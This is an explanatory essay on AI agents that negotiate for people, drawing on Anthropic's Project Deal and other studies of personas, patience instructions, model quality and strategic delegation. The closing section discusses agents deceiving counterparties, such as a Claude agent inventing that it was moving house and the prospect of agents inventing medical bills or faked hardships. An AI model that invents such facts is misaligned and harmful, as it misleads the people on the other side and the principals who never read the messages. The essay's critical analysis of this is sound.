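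Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, without exchanging any goods. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Some employees asked for aggression. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to seem nice and not like a haggler, because the other traders were coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's. The last column comes from a rough calculation based on the published p-values:

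| Result | Effect of aggressive instructions | *p* | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Seller's price, allowing for asking and minimum prices | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Price a buyer paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but using the stronger model made a measurable difference. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than the instructions.

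That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The ranges are wide enough that aggression could have been worth about as much as the better model. For buyers, a saving of $2.45 and an extra cost of the same size are both well within the range. The median item price was also only $12, so there was little money to bargain over.

The employees also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets. People who asked for aggression may have had different belongings or different ideas of what they were worth. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher on average, and this difference in asking prices accounted for almost all of the $6 gap. These people may have owned better things, or their higher asking prices may have raised the selling prices. In the second case, a principal could get the extra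 $6 by naming a higher price, without telling the agent to be aggressive.

### A cowboy down on his luck

One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy who was down on his luck and would be much happier if he got the item. The agent complied, and in one of the Opus-only markets it posted a request for a bike, calling it "this weary cowboy's last hope" and mentioning that it had up to $100 to spend.

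A colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs for around $75. The cowboy agent wiped away a tear, said it didn't have much, and proposed to "meet in the middle" at $55. The seller suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the cowboy accepted.

In another version of the market, a Haiku agent sold Rowan the same bike for $38. Rowan's instructions were the same both times, so the persona alone can't explain the $27 difference. Anthropic presents the two sales as an example of what a better model can do for a seller. But with only one sale by each model, much of the difference could be luck.

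The $65 price can also be explained without pity, since it is exactly halfway between $75 and $55. A buyer using any tone could have offered $55 and accepted the midpoint. The cowboy had also weakened its plea by announcing its budget. A principal that wants to profit from seeming poor would at least have to tell its agent not to reveal its budget.

Rowan probably wanted a funny agent more than a cheap bike, and the employee who wanted to be nice cared about coworkers' opinions. For principals like these, setting the agent's manner can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the price.

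A principal who does care about price may find it hard to learn which manner works. Employees with Haiku agents got worse deals on average but hardly noticed. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was even-handed, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku agent's results. A principal who sees only their own deals would have just as much trouble telling whether an agent's begging had saved them $2.

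### Models, manners and strategies

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times, varying the models and instructions itself rather than letting people choose them. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

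The agents were handicapped mainly by knowing too little about their principals. When Anthropic compared an agent's ranking of ten books with its principal's, they agreed on 61% of pairs of books, while guessing would get 50%. So a principal might gain more by spending another five minutes describing what they want than by choosing the agent's manner.

Anthropic notes some tension between these results and those of Imas and colleagues, who found that the text of the instructions explained most of the variation and that better models made little difference. But the experiments compared different things. Imas and colleagues measured the combined effect of all the differences between people's full bargaining plans. *Project Deal* compared people who had asked for aggression in a short interview with people who hadn't. A good plan could improve results a lot even if asking for aggression has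 no effect. The advantage of a better model also depends on which models are compared, and *Project Deal* compared Opus with the much weaker Haiku.

### Telling a seller to want more profit

An instruction can also change an agent's behaviour as intended and still lower its principal's gain. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model sell hotel rooms to a copy of itself. The seller could ask questions before offering a room at a price, with extras such as breakfast or a view. The researchers tried three sets of instructions for the seller. One stressed compliance with rules, a standard one described it as self-interested, and one put extra pressure on it to make a profit.

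| Seller's instructions | Seller's average profit | Buyer's average gain | Questions aimed at the buyer's limits, per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 25.8 | 66.4 | 0.17 |
| Standard | 57.5 | 45.7 | 0.17 |
| Profit pressure | 33.8 | 60.9 | 0.83 |

The seller under pressure asked five times as many questions of the kind that could help it charge more, but earned about 40% less than the standard seller. Most of what it lost went to the buyer. (The buyer's gains in the table are the total gains minus the seller's profit.)

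This test covered only three buyers with two conversations each, so the difference between 0.17 and 0.83 is the difference between one question and five. Zhu and Chang call the result inconclusive and warn against reading it as evidence that profit pressure generally backfires. Small samples also proved unstable elsewhere in their study. They took the four buyers who had seemed to benefit most from a set of marketplace rules and ran those cases three more times, and the average improvement fell from 229 points to 38.

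Still, the test is a useful warning for a principal, because the seller's messages would have looked like those of an agent trying harder to make money. Only the profits showed otherwise, and a principal would need many negotiations with each version to see the difference reliably.

### Telling an agent to be patient

Instructions about time have produced much clearer effects. In bargaining theory, the side that loses less from delay gets the larger share, because it can better afford to reject an offer and wait. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model makes this exact for two sides that take turns making offers. Suppose each side's gain keeps a fraction *d* of its value for each round of delay. The side that moves first then gets this share of the surplus:

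(1 − *d* of the other side) ÷ (1 − *d* of the first side × *d* of the other side)

If the surplus is 20 ZUP and both sides lose 10% per round, *d* is 0.9 for each. A seller that moves first then gets 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or 53%, of the surplus, which is 10.5 ZUP. If the seller's agent bargains as though it lost only 5% per round, and the buyer believes it does, the seller gets 0.1 ÷ 0.145, or 69%, which is 13.8 ZUP.

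The principal still loses 10% per round, whatever its agent's instructions. In Rubinstein's model this doesn't matter because the two sides agree at once, but real agents take longer. The extra 3.3 ZUP would make up for two more rounds of delay, but not three.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested this kind of instruction in supply chain negotiations between a buyer that knew how strong demand was and a seller that didn't. The two had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The study covered 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Liang and Xu distinguish the principal's real cost of delay from the patience written into its agent's instructions, which the principal can set freely.

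A well-chosen setting raised the principal's actual payoff by an economically meaningful amount. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a firm can't simply ask for as much patience as possible. The models already took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the available surplus.

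Of the factors Liang and Xu varied, patience accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the surplus. The model's capability, the buyer's type and who moved first accounted for the other 10%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, but they show that an instruction about patience can matter more than the choice between a strong model and a weaker one.

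The patience instruction is a number for how quickly the gains shrink, so it changes the agent's goal as well as its manner. Eom and Khandwekar's line about needing cash quickly had the opposite effect, leading their sellers to accept less. In the supply-chain game, both sides' instructions also included the patience figures, so the counterpart knew how patient the agent was. A seller's agent on an ordinary marketplace would have to convince the buyer through its conduct that it is patient.

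Liang and Xu also tested what happened when agents could exchange only numbers. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 42% to 51%. With Google's stronger models, removing messages favoured the seller. The effect of messages therefore depended on the model, and a principal can't assume that any given style of talking is better than silence. The split also varied by supplier. With the same model on both sides, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

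### When both principals choose a manner

So far, one principal has changed its instructions while the other's stayed the same. If toughness pays, the other principal can use it too.

Take the game with a surplus of 20 ZUP, and suppose that two plain agents always agree and split it evenly. A tough agent gets 14 ZUP from a plain one when they reach a deal, but a tenth of these negotiations fail. It therefore averages 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, and the plain agent averages 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Two tough agents split the surplus evenly if they agree, which happens with probability *p*. These numbers are invented. In each cell, the seller's average gain comes first:

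| | Plain buyer | Tough buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain seller | 10, 10 | 5.4, 12.6 |
| Tough seller | 12.6, 5.4 | 10*p*, 10*p* |

Against a plain counterpart, a principal gets 12.6 from a tough agent and 10 from a plain one. Against a tough counterpart, it gets 10*p* from a tough agent and 5.4 from a plain one, so the tough agent is better if *p* is above 54%.

If two tough agents agree 60% of the time, each principal should choose a tough agent whatever the other does. Both then average 6 ZUP, although they would have had 10 each with plain agents. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

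When *p* is 50%, two tough agents average only 5 each, so a principal that expects a tough counterpart should choose a plain agent and earn 5.4. The stable outcome is for one side to be tough and the other plain, but each principal would rather have the tough agent. If many principals meet at random and can't tell whom they will face, the share of tough agents settles at 2.6 ÷ (8 − 10*p*), where tough and plain agents earn the same.

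| Chance that two tough agents agree | Share of principals choosing tough | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 9.5 |
| 60% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 54% | 100% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 87% | 6.0 |
| 30% | 52% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 33% | 8.5 |

Principals do worst when two tough agents often fail to agree, but not quite often enough to deter any principal from choosing one. If two tough agents never agreed, only a third of principals would choose a tough agent, and the average gain would be higher than at 60%. Toughness on both sides does little harm when the agents nearly always reach a deal.

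The published experiments give values of *p* across almost all of this range. Jeon and colleagues' competitive and cunning agents had few draws, which suggests a high value. But when Long and colleagues set agents with learned emotional strategies against each other, the agents agreed only 15% of the time.

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of agent as a game that the principals play before negotiation starts. In their main example, each principal chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second principal also decides whether to give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Both choose the cheap model and the second adds the tool, so each gets a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23.

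A platform that hosts the agents could change this, for example by banning the harmful option or charging for it, as Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest. In their example, banning the tool raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the principal that loses it slightly worse off, with 3.85.

In the persona game at 60%, a charge of slightly more than 2.6 ZUP for using a tough agent would make plain instructions better against either kind of counterpart. Nobody would then choose toughness, so nobody would pay the charge. But the platform would have to read every agent's instructions and decide which were tough.

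It could instead charge for impasses, which it can see without reading anything, but this would work badly. A tough agent reaches an impasse with a plain one only a tenth of the time, so the charge would have to exceed 26 ZUP, more than the whole surplus, to make a plain agent the better choice for its principal. The charge would also punish agents that rightly walk away when no price suits both sides.

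### Whether an unseen instruction can commit anyone

Economists call it strategic delegation when a principal gains by sending an agent whose goals or orders differ from its own. In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede. For example, a seller might send an agent with orders never to accept less than 55 ZUP. If a buyer with a limit of 60 knows about the orders and knows that the agent can't change them, it should pay 55, because otherwise it gets nothing.

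Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied the idea to competing firms in 1987. They showed that an owner who cares only about profit can gain by rewarding a manager partly for revenue. The manager then produces more than one rewarded only for profit would, and a rival that knows this produces less.

For example, suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they produce. An owner can pay its manager for profit alone, or 70% for profit and 30% for revenue. A manager on the mixed reward behaves as though each unit cost 28.

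| Managers' rewards | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both paid for profit alone | 400 | 400 |
| First on the mixed reward, and the second firm knows | 448 | 256 |
| Both on the mixed reward, and both know | 288 | 288 |
| First on the mixed reward, but the second firm doesn't know | 364 | 280 |

When the rival knows about the mixed reward, it cuts its output from 20 units to 16, and the first firm gains 48. If the rival doesn't know, it keeps making 20 units, and the first firm loses 36 by producing too much. The third row shows the same kind of trap that two tough agents face.

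An agent's private instructions are like the mixed reward in the last row. A counterpart can't respond to instructions it has never seen, but in a negotiation it can respond to the conduct they produce. If a seller's agent has refused 50 several times, the buyer may decide that only 55 will get a deal, even though it knows nothing about the seller's instructions. The tough agent in the invented game can therefore profit without any announcement.

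But a refusal is weaker than a visible commitment, because an agent that intends to give in later can also refuse at first. The buyer may keep waiting for a concession that never comes, and then both sides lose the deal. Telling the buyer "my instructions don't allow less than 55" doesn't solve this, because any seller's agent can say that.

To make an instruction work as Schelling described, a principal would have to show it to the counterpart and prove that the instruction couldn't be changed. A platform could do both by displaying part of each agent's instructions and locking them until the talks end. In *Project Deal*, employees couldn't revise their instructions once trading had begun, but the other agents couldn't see those instructions. The agents in Liang and Xu's experiment did know each other's patience, so a principal's gain there from a well-chosen setting is probably closer to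 the gain from a visible commitment than from a hidden one.

Even a visible order helps only if the counterpart responds sensibly to it. An agent that refuses unfair offers on principle would turn down 55, leaving both sides with nothing. If both principals can commit, a seller locked at 55 may face a buyer locked at 45, and the two can't reach a deal.

### When a feigned hardship is deception

Rowan's cowboy probably deceived nobody. It had already mentioned its $100, and a seller is unlikely to think that a weeping cowboy's troubles describe an Anthropic employee's finances. A plea is deceptive when it is meant to make the counterpart believe something false that would affect its decision.

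By this standard, tone alone is rarely enough. "Please, could you manage 48?" doesn't assert anything about the buyer, although a long and tearful version may be meant to create a false impression. "I can't pay more than 48" is false if the buyer's limit is 60, but many negotiators expect this kind of bluff and discount it. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't fall under that ban. "I lost my job last month" is different because it's a factual claim that the counterpart usually can't check, made to get money the counterpart would otherwise keep.

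Some people would defend even an invented hardship as part of the game, arguing that both sides know agents may have personas. That defence is stronger if a market's rules state that agents may invent things, but weak when the person on the other side is using an agent for the first time and doesn't know that the hardship could come from the other agent's instructions. The lie also harms people with real hardships, because sellers stop believing them.

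A principal that tells its agent to "fake being desperate" should be as responsible for the result as if it had given an employee the same order. This should hold even when the model chose the particular story, because the principal asked for a false impression, and inventing debts or illnesses is a predictable way to create one.

Other cases are less clear, because agents also invent facts that nobody asked for. In *Project Deal*, one employee's agent was arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog. The other agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. The detail was harmless, but an agent told to get a low price could just as easily invent a medical bill, and its principal might never read the messages.

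Such a principal hasn't lied, but it keeps the money, and it could have told its agent to state only personal facts that the principal had supplied. The argument for holding it responsible is stronger for a company that runs thousands of negotiations than for someone buying one bike, because the company can check a sample of the messages. The model's developer shares some of the responsibility, because it can train the model not to invent hardships and to refuse orders to fake them. The developer has less control when the principal lies to its own agent. An agent told that the buyer has lost a job will pass this on in good faith, and then only the principal has deceived anyone.

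Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for models that trade on people's behalf don't yet exist. Current rules on fraud and misrepresentation may still apply to what a principal says through software, but it's less clear how they would treat a false claim that no person intended or knew about.

An agent can describe false patience truthfully or deceptively. If a seller's agent writes "my instructions are to wait for a better offer", this is true even if the principal loses a lot by waiting. If it writes "my client loses nothing by waiting", it is lying about what the principal stands to lose. The first sentence might bring in less money, but a principal can use it without misleading anyone.
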